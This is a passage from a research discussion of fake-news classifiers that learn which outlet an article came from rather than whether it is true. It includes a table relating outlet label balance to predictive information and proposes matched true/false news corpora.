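Adding outlets to each class helps somewhat because the model has more names and styles to memorise, so features that many reliable outlets share become more useful. This may be one reason why Kishi and colleagues' model trained on hundreds of outlets transferred better than their ISOT model. But a model could still label every article correctly by memorising which outlets are reliable. When Zhou and colleagues tested RoBERTa on new outlets, it lost 17 points despite the variety in its training data.

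Results are more encouraging on a task where outlet and label are less closely tied. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) sorts French news articles by editorial desk, such as the economy section, and each outlet has several desks. CamemBERT, a French version of BERT, was 79.9% accurate on 2,100 articles from four outlets it hadn't seen, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven desks. *Le Monde* supplied 38% of the training articles, but a check with more balanced training data gave no sign that the model relied on that newspaper's style. The task is much easier than judging whether an article is true, because an article's subject is visible in its text.

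When the label is truth, the equivalent corpus has both true and false articles from each outlet. Suppose it has two outlets with the same number of articles, and half of all the articles are true. How well the outlet predicts truth then depends on how the true articles are split between the two outlets.

| True at outlet A | True at outlet B | Accuracy of a rule based on outlet | Information about the label |
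|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

In the last row, the outlet's name and house style are useless on their own. A rule based on them has the same loss as guessing (ln 2, or 0.69, per article), and any evidence of truth in the text would lower that loss. The same training method that finds the outlet in ISOT would therefore favour evidence in the content. A few exceptions per outlet are not enough, because in the second row the outlet still gives half a bit of information, and a model could learn it first.

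Giving every outlet the same mix of labels doesn't match real news, where some outlets are more reliable than others. A researcher could add an outlet's record afterwards as a separate input. Baly and colleagues did something similar for political leaning, using the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers. Adding the profiles raised the score of their BERT model trained on triplets from 51.4% to 72.0% on new outlets. The profiles alone scored 62.7%, so the article text also contributed.

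Verma suggests collecting corrected or retracted stories from a single outlet, or matching articles by outlet and topic. The manure story in ISOT, which corrects the name of one man's employer, shows some of the difficulties. To pair it with the earlier version, a researcher would need to find an archived copy of that version and delete the correction note, because the note reveals the label. The two texts might then differ only in the name of a government department, and a classifier with no evidence beyond the text would have to guess which name is right.

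Such a corpus would remove the source shortcut, but the task might still not be solvable from text. It might also teach a model to recognize reporters' mistakes, which differ from invented stories.

Finding false articles at reliable outlets also takes a lot of work. If an agency got 3% of its stories wrong, fact-checkers would have to check about 33,000 randomly chosen stories to find 1,000 false ones. That is 20 times as many articles as the five BuzzFeed journalists checked. Published corrections would save much of this work, but they cover only errors the outlet has admitted.

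Existing datasets only partly solve this problem. The BuzzFeed articles are labelled individually, but only about seven per outlet were mostly false. Xiao and Mayer's altered news excerpts include true and false versions in each outlet's style, but there are only 200 excerpts. Wan and colleagues built two larger sets by turning questions and answers into true statements, then changing the answers to make false ones. The true and false statements share an origin, but they aren't news articles, and a model might learn to recognise the alterations. In September 2026, Verma still listed a news corpus with true and false articles from the same publisher as future work.
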